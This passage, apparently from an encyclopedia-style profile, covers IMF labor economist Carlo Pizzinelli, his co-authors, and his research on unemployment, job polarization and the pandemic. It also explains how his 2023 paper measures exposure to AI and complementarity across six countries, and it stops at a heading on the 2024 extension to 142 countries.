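# Carlo Pizzinelli: IMF economist working on labor markets and AI

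## Who is Carlo Pizzinelli, and who are his co-authors?

Carlo Pizzinelli is a labor economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews the economies of its member countries and lends to governments in difficulty. His best-known paper, *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), examines which jobs artificial intelligence may take over and which it may support. It compares two rich countries, the United States and the United Kingdom, with four middle-income ones: Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. Most earlier empirical studies covered only the United States.

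In the paper, AI exposure is the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities or tasks a job requires. It doesn't indicate whether the worker gains or loses. Complementarity is the likelihood that AI will assist the worker in an exposed job rather than replace them. Much of a clerk's or a doctor's work may overlap with what AI can do, but people are presumably less willing to let an unsupervised machine make a diagnosis than do filing, so the doctor's job has higher complementarity.

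### Training and posts at the IMF

Pizzinelli received his PhD in economics from the University of Oxford, where he was at Keble College, in 2018. His website lists his interests as macroeconomics, labor economics and household finance. The three chapters of his thesis, *Essays on labor market dynamics with worker heterogeneity* (2018), use different methods to study separate questions about the macroeconomics of labor markets, but all consider how differences among workers matter for the economy as a whole. The thesis's library record also names an F. Zanetti, without a role. This is very likely Francesco Zanetti, who according to the University of Oxford's *Francesco Zanetti* page is a professor of economics there and spent eight years at the Bank of England before joining Oxford in 2012.

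The IMF's *Carlo Pizzinelli* page describes him as an economist in the European Department who previously worked in the Research, Western Hemisphere and Fiscal Affairs departments. His IMF biographies give no dates for these positions, but two country reports show that the page lists them from most recent to earliest.

Pizzinelli's earliest recorded post was in the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, which handles taxes and public spending. The IMF's *Barbados 2019 Article IV Consultation* (2019) lists him as the only member from that department on a mission of November 5–15, 2019. An Article IV consultation is the IMF's regular review of a member country's economy. This one also reviewed a four-year loan of about $288 million, under which Barbados was aiming for a budget surplus of 6 percent of GDP before interest payments. Much of the report covered tax reform, customs administration and the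 cost of state-owned enterprises, which is presumably why the team included a fiscal economist.

By May 2021 he had moved to the Western Hemisphere Department, which covers the Americas. The IMF's *St. Vincent and the Grenadines Request for Disbursement* (2021) lists him in a team of five that held talks with the government by conference call on May 25–27, about six weeks after the La Soufrière volcano began to erupt. IMF staff put the likely economic losses at around 30 percent of GDP. On July 1 the IMF's Executive Board approved $11.6 million in emergency financing, the first use of a lending window for large natural disasters. According to an older IMF biography, Pizzinelli also contributed to two issues of the *Regional Economic Outlook* while in that department.

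That older biography lists him in the Structural Reforms Unit of the Research Department. It is undated, but it was probably written between January 2022, when the newest blog post attached to it appeared, and March 2023, when his next IMF post came out. He was therefore most likely in the Research Department well before it issued the AI paper in October 2023.

His move to the European Department is harder to date. In March 2025 VoxDev, a website on the economics of developing countries, published an article by him on AI and jobs. The accompanying profile, *Carlo Pizzinelli*, already places him in the European Department. VoxDev could have updated the profile later, but it mentions two working papers on AI while his current IMF page mentions "several", which suggests that the profile is older than the IMF page. His latest post on the IMF's blog, from November 2025, is about AI and productivity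 in Europe.

### Whose views an IMF staff paper gives

Pizzinelli's AI research has come out mainly in two IMF series. IMF Working Papers describe research in progress and are published under their authors' names to invite comment. Staff Discussion Notes have a similar purpose but deal with policy, and the IMF's *Staff Discussion Notes* page describes them as generally brief, nontechnical and meant for a broad audience. Both series carry a cover disclaimer that the views are those of the authors and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Pizzinelli and his colleagues went further and took "sole responsibility" for what they had written.

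The cover also names an official who "authorized" the paper for distribution. For the 2023 paper this was Florence Jaumotte, an IMF economist whom the authors also thank for her comments. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, authorized *Gen-AI*, a Staff Discussion Note that Jaumotte co-wrote and that followed in January 2024 (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024). The person who cleared the 2023 paper was therefore a close colleague of its authors, unlike the anonymous referee of an academic journal.

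In a 2011 evaluation of the IMF's research, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office distinguished authorizing a publication for distribution from approving it. Approval means that someone above the authors has reviewed the content and agreed to it: senior management for the *World Economic Outlook*, the department concerned for a regional outlook. Authorization is less demanding and does not imply that anyone has validated the content. The office applied this description to working papers and staff position notes, a series that its evaluators say was later renamed staff discussion notes.

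The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that there was also no single procedure for reviewing working papers. In most departments a division chief read them, and some departments held seminars to gather comments. The office interviewed four current and former directors of the Research Department, who valued working papers as a way to bring staff research to the public but considered their technical quality very uneven. Most acknowledged that there was little screening. The directors were wary of fixing this with quality standards, which they feared could turn into censorship. One suggested an early seminar for every paper to vet work without censoring it.

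These findings are fifteen years old, and the IMF may well review papers differently now. But *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a note on new skills and AI, has a disclaimer with the same wording as the 2024 note.

A staff team also wrote the Barbados report, but wrote it for the Executive Board, which discussed it on December 16, 2019. The IMF then published a summary of the directors' assessment, in which they agreed with the thrust of the staff's appraisal. The 2023 paper on AI has no such summary, and its estimates are those of Pizzinelli and his four co-authors. It would be a mistake to report them as the IMF's position, although the disclaimer does not mean that the IMF disagrees with them.

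### The co-authors of the 2023 paper

The 2023 paper lists Pizzinelli first, followed by Augustus Panton, Marina Mendes Tavares, Mauro Cazzaniga and Longji Li. He can be called the lead author because the names are not in alphabetical order and he is a corresponding author, along with Tavares. The 2024 note lists its eight authors alphabetically, so Cazzaniga's first position does not indicate that he was the lead author.

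All five worked on that note with Jaumotte, Giovanni Melina and Emma Rockall. The five also wrote "A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI", a 2025 article in the American Economic Association's *AEA Papers and Proceedings*. Marina Mendes Tavares's page on RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists the article. Some of them had worked together before they turned to AI. In March 2023 Pizzinelli, Tavares, Jaumotte and Myrto Oikonomou published a post on the IMF's blog about digital technology during the pandemic, and Li's CV lists a Staff Discussion Note on that subject from the same year.

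**Marina Mendes Tavares** has a background in studying inequality. She has a first degree in economics from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, a master's in mathematics from Brazil's National Institute for Pure and Applied Math and a 2011 PhD in economics from the University of Minnesota, according to the IMF's *Marina Mendes Tavares* page. She then taught for two and a half years at ITAM, a university in Mexico. According to her CV (Tavares 2023), she started at the IMF on a contract in January 2014 and moved to the Research Department in May 2019.

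Before that move, she led a working group, run by the IMF and the British government's development ministry, on how macroeconomic policy and inequality affect each other. The group built a toolkit that IMF teams have used to consider inequality in country reviews and lending programs. She also taught IMF economists to work with heterogeneous-agent models, which represent many different households instead of a single average one. The 2023 paper similarly breaks down exposure to AI by gender, education, age and earnings.

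Tavares's October 2023 IMF page lists her interests as macroeconomics, public finance and inequality, but not AI. Her later VoxDev profile lists her as a senior economist and adds AI, labor markets, gender and climate change to her interests. She has also published on AI without Pizzinelli, including the 2026 note on skills and "The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap" (2025). The latter is an IMF Working Paper by seven authors, including Li, and is listed on RePEc under *Marina Mendes Tavares*.

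**Augustus Panton**, like Pizzinelli, has moved from the Research Department to the European Department. As of May 2026 he was working on the regional outlook and on the Hungary country team, according to the IMF's *Augustus Panton* page. In Research he followed the G-20 economies and contributed to the *World Economic Outlook*. He has a PhD in economics from the Australian National University, where he also lectured.

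He spent his early career in Liberia, where he was an economist at the central bank, a senior economist at the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, and head of the finance ministry's unit for customs risk management and trade facilitation. His research interests now include AI and its effect on labor markets, energy security, the order in which governments should carry out structural reforms, and the relation between climate policy and monetary policy.

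**Longji Li** was still a doctoral student when the paper came out. In a CV from November that year, Li (2023) dates his PhD from American University in Washington to 2024, and VoxDev's profile *Longji Li* confirms that he has since received it. His earlier degrees were in accounting and finance (Lancaster University), banking (City, University of London) and international affairs (Pennsylvania State University). He joined the IMF's Research Department as a research officer in 2021.

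Li's dissertation is about taxes. He ran a large collection of news articles and presidential documents through a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text by subject, and used the results to build two indices going back to the Truman administration. One measures the intensity of news about coming tax increases, and the other does the same for tax cuts. He found that news of a tax increase stimulates output in the short term, and that firms with more market power respond by bringing forward more of their investment. All of his work on AI has been co-written, including the 2026 note on skills.

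**Mauro Cazzaniga** is the only one of the five with a non-IMF affiliation in the 2023 paper. He is listed under FGV in São Paulo, where he took a master's degree in economics. He worked on projects about AI and labor markets as a research assistant in the IMF's Research Department, according to his VoxDev profile. He has since become a PhD student in finance at the MIT Sloan School of Management, with research interests in macroeconomics, banking and credit.

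## What did he study before AI, and how did that work lead to it?

Before 2023, Pizzinelli wrote about unemployment over the business cycle, about wages and routine jobs in the United Kingdom, and about the labor market during the pandemic. The IMF's author page lists his field as labor markets and structural transformation, the slow shift of employment between industries and occupations.

### Why unemployment responds more when productivity is low

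A drop in productivity raises unemployment, but the size of the rise depends on the state of the economy at the time. In *State Dependence in Labor Market Fluctuations*, Pizzinelli, Theodoridis and Zanetti (2020) measured this dependence for the United States and built a model to explain it. The *International Economic Review* received their manuscript in April 2017, the year before Pizzinelli got his doctorate. The third author is Francesco Zanetti of Oxford, which makes it even more likely that he is the F. Zanetti in the record of Pizzinelli's thesis.

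The authors used quarterly data from 1950 to 2014 on productivity, hours worked, the unemployment rate, the separation rate (the chance that a worker loses or leaves a job and becomes unemployed) and the job-finding rate (the chance that an unemployed person finds work). An ordinary vector autoregression predicts each series from the past values of all of them, with one set of coefficients for the whole period. Their threshold version has two sets and switches between them depending on whether the previous quarter's productivity, relative to its trend, was above or below a cutoff. They estimated the cutoff together with the coefficients and found it at the 58th percentile, so "low productivity" covers more than half of all quarters, not just recessions.

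Below the cutoff, unemployment, separations and job finding all respond more than twice as strongly to a productivity shock as they do above it. Productivity itself responds about equally in both cases, so the labor market is more sensitive in weak times for reasons other than larger shocks. In the long run, productivity shocks explain 56 percent of the unpredictable variation in unemployment below the cutoff, compared with 16 percent above it.

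To explain this, Pizzinelli and colleagues used a search model, in which job seekers and vacancies take time to find each other. A worker's output is *a* × *x*, where *a* is the productivity of the whole economy and *x* is specific to the job. Each level of *a* has a minimum *x*, below which the firm and the worker gain nothing by staying together and the job ends. When *a* falls, the minimum rises, and every job whose *x* is between the old minimum and the new one ends.

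The number of jobs that end when the minimum rises depends on where it started. Few jobs have a very low *x*, and the number climbs toward the middle of the distribution. In good times the minimum is very low, so raising it a little ends few jobs. The same rise ends many more in weak times, when the minimum is already closer to the middle. Hiring works similarly, because a new match below the minimum never becomes a job.

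The authors then compared the model with the data. For each rate they divided its volatility below the cutoff by its volatility above it, counting only the movements that productivity shocks cause:

| | Ratio in the data | Ratio in the model | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 2.04 | 1.92 | 88 percent |
| Separation rate | 2.28 | 1.98 | 76 percent |
| Job-finding rate | 2.01 | 1.37 | 36 percent |

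A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between good and weak times, so the share reproduced is the model's ratio minus 1, divided by the data's ratio minus 1. For unemployment this is 0.92/1.04, or 88 percent. The shares don't measure the size of the swings, which the model understates. Below the cutoff, the standard deviation of unemployment is 0.66 percentage points in the model and 1.22 in the data.

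The poor fit for job finding matters more over time, because separations account for about 80 percent of the difference in unemployment in the quarter of the shock, but job finding accounts for nearly all of it by the eighth quarter. The model still reproduces about 75 percent of the difference at that point. Separations are clearly important to the result. Making all workers equally productive, so that jobs end only at random, and also ruling out searching for a new job while employed lowers the ratio for unemployment to 1.52. Ruling out only that search leaves it at 1.95.

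### Routine jobs and young workers in the United Kingdom

Job polarization is a fall in the share of middle-wage jobs and a rise in the shares of better-paid and worse-paid jobs. Economists link it to the loss of routine jobs, such as those of secretaries and postal workers, in which much of the work follows rules that are easy to codify and therefore to automate. Dabla-Norris, Pizzinelli and Rappaport (2019), in *Job Polarization and the Declining Fortunes of the Young*, asked which British workers this loss had hurt most.

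The three economists used UK Labour Force Survey data from 2001 to 2018 on workers aged 21 to 65. They sorted occupations into routine, abstract (managers, professionals and some technicians) and manual (non-routine work such as caring or serving in restaurants). The survey's respondents change over time, so the economists followed groups born in the same five-year period instead of individuals.

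The routine share of employment fell by about 10 percentage points, while the abstract share rose by almost as much and the manual share hardly changed. For the country as a whole, this looks more like a shift to higher-skilled jobs than growth at both ends of the skill range. Much of the shift came from rising education. The share of workers with a college education rose by more than 15 points, and these workers are far more likely to hold abstract jobs.

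Polarization is easier to see among people without a college education. Among women in this group, the share in routine jobs fell from 55.5 to 44.7 percent, while the shares in abstract and manual jobs both rose. Among college-educated workers, the share in abstract jobs instead fell slightly, from about 72 percent in 2001 to about 70 percent in 2018. The paper's term for this is occupational downgrading.

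Young workers also fell behind in pay. The hourly wage gap between people aged 21–34 and those aged 35–49 grew from £1.90 to £3.10 in 2010 prices, or from 17 to 27 percent of the younger group's average wage. Dabla-Norris and colleagues tried to separate the effects of age, calendar year and birth cohort, which is difficult because age and birth year together determine the calendar year. They grouped births into five-year cohorts and described age with a smooth curve, so the results depend partly on those choices. By this method, cohort effects account for about half of the increase in the gap.

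Women without a college education did worst. Those born in 1990–1994 earned 14 percent less within each type of occupation than those born in 1965–1969. The paper projects that, if 2018 conditions persist, their lifetime earnings will be 15 percent lower than those of workers born in the 1960s. Only about a third of the cohort effect on these women's lifetime earnings comes from the kinds of jobs they hold. The rest comes from lower pay within the same kind of job, which the decline of routine work does not directly explain. The cohort effect is the difference that remains after accounting for age and year, and the paper only suggests possible causes: poorly matched skills, involuntary part-time work and the shift from manufacturing to services.

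Dabla-Norris, Pizzinelli and Rappaport returned to the subject in 2022 with *Are Low-Skill Women Being Left Behind?*, which noted that wage inequality for British women without a college education had been widening since before the pandemic.

### Jobs and digital skills in the pandemic

In 2021 employers in several rich countries had unusually many vacancies, although fewer people were working than before the pandemic. One possible reason was mismatch: people were looking for work in industries or occupations that were not hiring. *Has COVID-19 Induced Labor Market Mismatch?* (Pizzinelli and Shibata, 2022) measured mismatch in the United States and the United Kingdom up to the third quarter of 2021. It rose sharply at first but returned to its earlier level within a few quarters, and it reduced employment less than it had after the 2008 financial crisis. The paper was published in *Labour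 Economics* in 2023.

The two economists reported in a blog post, *Why jobs are plentiful while workers are scarce* (Pizzinelli and Shibata, 2022), that mismatch explained about 18 percent of the remaining shortfall in employment in the United States and 11 percent in the United Kingdom. Older workers who had left the labor force explained around 35 percent in both countries. Mothers of young children accounted for another 16 percent in the United States but none in the United Kingdom, possibly because British nurseries had stayed open.

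In *Labor Market Tightness in Advanced Economies* (Duval, Ji and colleagues, 2022), a larger team that included Tavares and Li extended the question to other countries. They combined national employment and vacancy figures with survey data on individual workers from countries such as Canada and Spain. In the median country, low-skilled workers made up over two-thirds of the employment shortfall and older workers about a third, with some overlap between the two groups. Mismatch accounted for only about a tenth.

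In Britain and the United States, the shortage of workers added 4 to 6 percentage points to annual wage growth in low-pay industries between mid-2020 and late 2021, compared with at least 1.5 points across the whole economy. Duval and colleagues also noted that vacancies had risen even in the face-to-face and low-skilled jobs that the pandemic had hit hardest. The fear that COVID-19 would permanently destroy such jobs, including through automation, had not come true by then.

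Technology was the main subject of the next study. Soh, Oikonomou and colleagues (2022), in *Did the COVID-19 Recession Increase the Demand for Digital Occupations*, asked whether American employers wanted more digital workers after the shock and whether the change lasted. Pizzinelli and Tavares were among the five authors. They measured how digital each job was with O\*NET, a US database that describes the skills, tasks and working conditions of more than 900 occupations. It rates both the importance and the level of computer knowledge (K) and of working with computers (W) in each occupation. After converting the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100, the authors calculated:

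Digital score = ½ × (√(K level × K importance) + √(W level × W importance))

They counted occupations in the top half of the scores as digital. This group included network administrators but also tax preparers, and made up about 53 percent of American workers before the pandemic.

Soh and colleagues could not separate the effect of the recession from other trends using national figures alone, so they compared regions. They used each region's earlier mix of industries and the national change in employment in each industry to estimate how hard the recession should have hit that region. They looked at employment by state and at vacancies on the job site Indeed in 937 urban and rural areas. The digital share of employment rose by up to 3.5 percentage points more in a hard-hit region (90th percentile) than in a lightly hit one (10th percentile), and the corresponding figure for vacancies was 3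 points. Both differences had disappeared by mid-2022.

Digital employment and vacancies also fell in the hard-hit regions, but the digital share rose temporarily because other jobs fell further. Digital jobs that people could do from home drove the initial rise in the share of vacancies. From the third quarter of 2020, digital jobs that could not be done from home, such as chemical engineer or avionics technician, kept the share elevated.

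The study gives each occupation a fixed score from before the pandemic, so it can measure people moving between occupations but not an occupation becoming more digital. O\*NET updates its computer ratings for only about 100 occupations a year, too few to measure that change.

Pizzinelli's March 2023 blog post on digital technology looked at advanced economies in general. According to the IMF's summary, digital technology protected jobs and productivity during the pandemic, and lagging countries sped up their adoption of it, although gaps remained. This does not contradict the American result, because firms can adopt more technology without hiring a larger share of their workers into digital occupations.

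### From digital jobs to AI

The link between this work and his research on AI is an inference from the papers, and the best evidence for it is their similar method. In the digital study, Pizzinelli and his co-authors used O\*NET to give every occupation a technology score, converted the scores to an international classification of occupations, and matched them to data on jobs. In the 2023 paper on AI, he and his colleagues did much the same with an existing index of AI exposure and a new measure of complementarity, also built from O\*NET. They applied these to more than 400 occupations in six countries.

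A weakness of this method also recurs in his work. In the UK study, Dabla-Norris and her colleagues warned that a classification of tasks based on American jobs might not fit the same jobs elsewhere. The AI paper does not account for these possible differences. They could matter more there, because an office job in India may differ more from its American counterpart than a British one does.

The papers also share contributors. Tavares co-wrote the tightness note, the digital study and the AI paper. Li co-wrote the tightness note and the AI paper, and was a research assistant on the digital study. Jaumotte commented on the digital study and authorized it, and later did the same for the AI paper. By October 2023 this group had been working together on jobs and technology for more than a year, and AI was an obvious next subject.

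The business-cycle article has a much weaker connection to AI. Both it and the AI paper deal with differences among workers and with who loses a job, but the AI paper doesn't use the article's data or model. Pizzinelli was also still writing about other subjects. In September 2023, a month before the AI paper came out, he and Gabriela Cugat published a post on the IMF's blog about market reforms and public debt in developing countries.

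Researchers studying routine jobs look at which tasks a machine can do. In the AI paper, Pizzinelli and colleagues argued that this is hard to determine for AI, which is still developing, and that tasks alone give too narrow a view of which jobs it might replace. They therefore also considered the conditions in which people work, such as how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, and how much training a job requires.

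## How does the 2023 paper measure exposure to AI, and what did it find?

The 2023 paper starts from the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), a ranking of occupations that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. Pizzinelli and colleagues then lower the scores of occupations in which they expect AI to assist workers, and call the result the complementarity-adjusted AIOE (C-AIOE).

### From AI applications to a score for each occupation

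The AIOE covers ten applications of AI: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, generating images, reading comprehension, language modeling, translation, speech recognition and recognizing instruments in music. Felten, Raj and Seamans matched these to 52 human abilities from O\*NET, such as memorization and static strength, using crowd-sourced ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, is rated 0.89 for translation but 0.37 for image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure to AI (A).

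An occupation's AIOE is the average exposure of the 52 abilities, weighted by how prevalent (L) and how important (I) each one is in that occupation:

AIOE = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

Jobs that rely on memory and reasoning therefore score high, and jobs that rely on strength and stamina score low. Dancers have the lowest score and genetic counselors the highest, according to *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025).

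The index only ranks occupations against each other, so it can't show how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. Pizzinelli and colleagues call an occupation highly exposed if its AIOE is above the median for all occupations, so about half of all occupations are highly exposed. Countries differ in how many people work in these occupations. The index also leaves out AI that is combined with robots.

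### Adjusting for complementarity

To measure complementarity (θ), the authors used other parts of O\*NET. The database rates each occupation on 57 "work contexts", the physical and social conditions of the job. The authors chose 11 of these and added the job zone, a five-step scale of the education, training and experience that an occupation requires. They grouped the ratings into six components:

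| Component | O\*NET ratings | Why AI might assist the worker instead of replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking | Persuading a jury or explaining a diagnosis takes empathy and adaptability |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for outcomes; responsibility for others' health | Someone has to be accountable |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work; physical proximity to others | Replacing the worker would also take advanced and costly machinery |
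| Criticality | Consequence of errors; freedom of decisions; frequency of decisions | People will want human oversight of serious decisions |
| Routine | Degree of automation (reversed); unstructured work | Work that is hard to codify is harder for AI to do alone |
| Skills | Job zone | Long training leaves room for learning to use AI |

The work contexts have values from 0 to 100, and the authors multiply the job zone by 20 to put it on a similar scale. They average the ratings within each component, average the six components and divide by 100 to get θ. The components count equally but contain different numbers of ratings, so the job zone makes up a sixth of θ and the consequence of errors only an eighteenth.

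The lowest θ is 0.31, for hand cutters and trimmers, and the highest is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. The median is 0.58. The adjusted score is:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θmin))

Suppose a job has an AIOE of 1.0. Its score stays at 1.0 if it has the minimum θ of 0.31, but falls to 1 − (0.58 − 0.31) = 0.73 if it has the median θ of 0.58. With the surgeons' θ, the highest, it would score 0.53, so the adjustment removes at most 47 percent.

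Telemarketers and lawyers have similar AIOE, but telemarketers have a very low θ because AI can easily take over much of what they do, such as describing products and recording customers' details. Lawyers have a high θ, and the authors expect AI to make them more productive if they have the skills to use it. Surgeons have the highest θ, but complementarity matters less for them because their exposure is below the median, meaning that AI overlaps less with their work.

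### Results in six countries

Pizzinelli and colleagues applied both indices to national surveys of workers aged 16 to 64. The surveys for Brazil, Colombia and the United Kingdom are from 2022, those for the United States and South Africa from 2019, and India's from 2018–19. The authors avoided 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic.

Before the adjustment, Britain and the United States are more exposed than the other countries. The most exposed fifth of occupations employs 40 percent of British workers and almost 30 percent of American workers, but less than 15 percent of workers in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. India is the least exposed, with about 70 percent of its workers in the bottom two-fifths of occupations. Exposure differs mainly because the countries have different mixes of jobs. Nearly 30 percent of British workers are professionals, while over 30 percent of Indian workers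 are in agriculture.

The adjustment almost closes the gap in exposure between the rich countries and Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. Managers and professionals, who account for much of the extra exposure in the rich countries, also have the highest complementarity, so their scores fall most, leaving clerical workers with the highest scores. India's position hardly changes, because farm work scores low on both indices.

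The share of workers at risk differs between countries. According to an appendix to the paper, 54.6 percent of US employment is in highly exposed occupations: 24.1 percent with high complementarity and 30.5 percent with low complementarity. In Brazil, Colombia and South Africa, nearly 40 percent of workers are highly exposed, about half of them with low complementarity. In India, 26 percent of workers are highly exposed, including 12 percent of all workers who also have low complementarity. The rich countries thus have both more workers whom AI might replace and more whom it might help, which the authors call a more "polarized" impact.

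The paper's main text also gives two figures that are hard to reconcile with its other results: 49.8 percent of American workers in "highly complementary occupations" and 29.7 percent in jobs with high exposure but low complementarity. These can't be two parts of the highly exposed group, because they add up to almost 80 percent, while the paper's figures by sex imply that the group is about 60 percent of workers. The 49.8 percent may include jobs with low exposure, but this explanation is uncertain because the appendix gives a share of only 40.2 percent for all high-complementarity jobs.

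Women are more exposed than men in every country except India. In the United States, 68 percent of women and 51 percent of men are in highly exposed occupations, and in Brazil the figures are 52 and 32 percent. Men do more manual work, which has low exposure. Women hold more professional jobs, where complementarity is high, but in most of the countries they also hold more clerical jobs, where it is low. In India, where many women work in agriculture, 24 percent of women are highly exposed, compared with 28 percent of men.

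Education makes a larger difference. In most of the countries, about 90 percent of workers with a college degree are highly exposed, compared with less than 20 percent of those who didn't finish high school. But graduates are much more likely to have jobs in which AI may help them. In the United Kingdom, the share of workers in exposed jobs with high complementarity rises from 17 percent among the least educated to over 50 percent among graduates, while the share in exposed jobs with low complementarity rises only from 26 to 36 percent.

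Exposed jobs with low complementarity are spread fairly evenly across the earnings distribution, while exposed jobs with high complementarity are concentrated at the top, especially in the middle-income countries. If θ, the paper's measure of complementarity, is right, AI's risks are therefore shared more equally than its benefits. Exposure has no clear pattern by age, although the youngest workers tend to be less exposed than those in mid-career.

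### Ireland and Canada

The Irish government used the same method in *AI: Friend or Foe?*, published in June 2024. The study found that 63 percent of employment was relatively exposed, according to *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland*, a later presentation by a government economist (Hrynczuk, 2026). Wilson (2024) divides this into 33 percent of jobs that AI may complement and 30 percent that it may replace. In Ireland, 76 percent of women and 51 percent of men are in highly exposed jobs, an even larger gap than in the United States.

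Irish civil servants published a version in an academic journal the following year as *Occupational exposures, complementarity and the potential consequences of A.I.* (Williamson, Coates and colleagues, 2025). They confirmed that both exposure and complementarity rise with education. But unlike the 2023 paper, they found that younger workers were more exposed than older ones.

Statistics Canada's *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024) applied the index to census data. It put 31 percent of employees in exposed jobs with low complementarity, 29 percent in exposed jobs with high complementarity and 40 percent in jobs with low exposure. All computer and information systems professionals were in the low-complementarity group. Their number grew by 39 percent between 2016 and 2021, the fastest growth of any occupational group in the study.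 This growth came before ChatGPT, so it doesn't disprove the index, but it does show that demand for a job depends on many other things. The Canadian researchers call the index "subjective" and expect it to become less applicable as AI improves.

### How much depends on the authors' choices

Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 11 work contexts by their own judgment, and they tested the choice in several ways. Correlations between the six components range from −0.35 (physical conditions and skills) to 0.60 (communication and skills), whereas components that all measured the same thing would be strongly correlated. They also ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions in the data, and found that the two most important dimensions explain only about 65 percent of the variation. They conclude that the components capture different aspects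 of complementarity.

They also recalculated θ six times, leaving out one component each time. With all six, θ has a weak positive correlation of 0.17 with the AIOE. The correlation rises to 0.41 without physical conditions and falls to −0.21 without skills, the component based on training level. Whether highly exposed jobs tend to have high or low complementarity therefore depends on including that component.

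The skills component could affect the main result. The authors report that professionals are the only broad group whose rank would change much without it, and professionals are a large part of why the adjustment narrows the gap between countries. They tested the country comparison with a different formula and a smaller adjustment, but not with a component left out.

The alternative formula was exponential, AIOE × e^−(θ − θmin), and gave nearly the same results. For the job with the median θ in the earlier example, it gives a score of 0.76 instead of 0.73.

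The scale of the AIOE is a further problem. In the Canadian study, scores lie between about 5 and 7, so the most exposed occupation scores at most 40 percent more than the least exposed one, but adjusting for θ can lower a score by nearly half. On that scale, θ can affect an occupation's rank more than exposure does. The US results are consistent with this. Cognitive jobs make up 86 percent of employment in the top tenth of occupations by AIOE, but routine jobs make up 69 percent in the top tenth by C-AIOE.

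Two recent studies of other indices show that such choices matter in general. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared AI exposure with 21 O\*NET ratings of working conditions and found that combining repetitive work with a lack of discretion hid differences between them. The routine component of θ similarly averages how automated a job is with how freely workers can set their own tasks. θ also includes discretion in another component, as the freedom to make decisions.

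In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that their count of exposed workers depended heavily on how much weight they gave to AI uses that need software not yet built, a choice that no data can settle. They recommend that researchers state such choices, report results under the alternatives and update their indices as AI changes. Pizzinelli and colleagues stated their choices and reported results under some alternatives. They didn't compare θ with what happened to workers, which would have been difficult less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

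### The same job in different countries

O\*NET describes American jobs. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, few other countries have such a detailed database. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore assume that an occupation involves essentially the same activities and abilities everywhere. They argue that differences in equipment between countries are unlikely to alter these activities and abilities much, partly because the classification of occupations already reflects such differences. For example, a worker in a factory with very little machinery counts as a manufacturing laborer, not as a machine operator.

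Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, tested this assumption with surveys from 53 countries that ask people what they do at work. They used 18 questions, such as how often respondents use spreadsheets, read professional journals or do long physical work. They used American data to estimate how the answers relate to the abilities in the AIOE, then used these estimates to score workers elsewhere. For US occupations, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with the original index.

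Average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the US level when each occupation was given its American score in every country. The gap grew to 0.8 when the scores were based on what workers there reported doing. Differences in tasks within occupations explained 78 percent of the variation between countries, and differences in the mix of occupations explained 31 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the two overlap. The adjustment for local tasks was especially large for managers, professionals and technicians.

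These same groups drive the results of the 2023 paper. The paper probably overstates exposure in the middle-income countries, so the true gap before adjusting for complementarity is probably wider. It is unknown whether the adjustment would still close that gap, because Lewandowski and colleagues didn't measure complementarity. θ also comes from American data, and a manager of a small shop in India may have less training and make less consequential decisions than the American managers O\*NET describes.

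The 78 percent may not apply fully to the 2023 paper, however. Lewandowski and colleagues used broad occupational groups, so some of what they counted as differences within an occupation may be differences between the detailed jobs in it. Demombynes and colleagues also expect American data to overstate exposure in poorer countries, but by less when the data use detailed codes, which distinguish 572 occupations instead of 49. Pizzinelli and colleagues used the detailed codes for every country except India, whose survey has less detail.

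Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that their index omits several factors, including IT infrastructure, the relative cost of labor and capital, and new tasks that AI may create. They also point out that workers can lose their jobs to AI even if nobody in their country uses it, because companies can move the work abroad and automate it there. A high θ doesn't protect everyone in an occupation, since workers who can't use AI may lose out to those who can.

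### What happens if people delegate more to AI

Much of θ rests on what people will be willing to leave to a machine, and this can change. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore add a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − *w* × (θ − θmin))

The formula gives the original adjustment when *w* = 1 and the plain AIOE when *w* = 0. Lowering *w* represents a society overcoming its reservations about using AI without supervision and the technical obstacles to doing so. At *w* = 0.5, the job with the median θ scores 0.865 instead of 0.73. The gap between the rich countries and most of the middle-income ones remains substantial at that weight, so the finding that it nearly closes depends on giving complementarity its full weight.

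The authors gave driving and medical diagnosis as examples of tasks that people may hesitate to delegate to AI. Passengers in several US cities now routinely delegate driving to Waymo's paid driverless service.

Lowering *w* would not capture this well, because the AIOE itself doesn't cover AI combined with machines such as cars. Even setting *w* to 0 only returns a job's score to its AIOE, and the Canadian study places all transport and heavy equipment operators in the low-exposure group.

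Medicine is closer to what the authors had in mind. Suppose a regulator let an AI system prescribe drugs for a single skin condition, with doctors approving every prescription at first and later checking only a sample. A falling *w* represents this kind of gradual loosening, but it changes the scores of all occupations at once, while the regulator's decision would affect one small part of doctors' work.

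## What has he concluded about AI since 2023?

In January 2024, three months after the paper on six countries, Pizzinelli and seven colleagues extended its method to most of the world in the Staff Discussion Note *Gen-AI*. He has since co-written working papers on how workers change occupations, on inequality and on productivity in Europe.

### From six countries to 142

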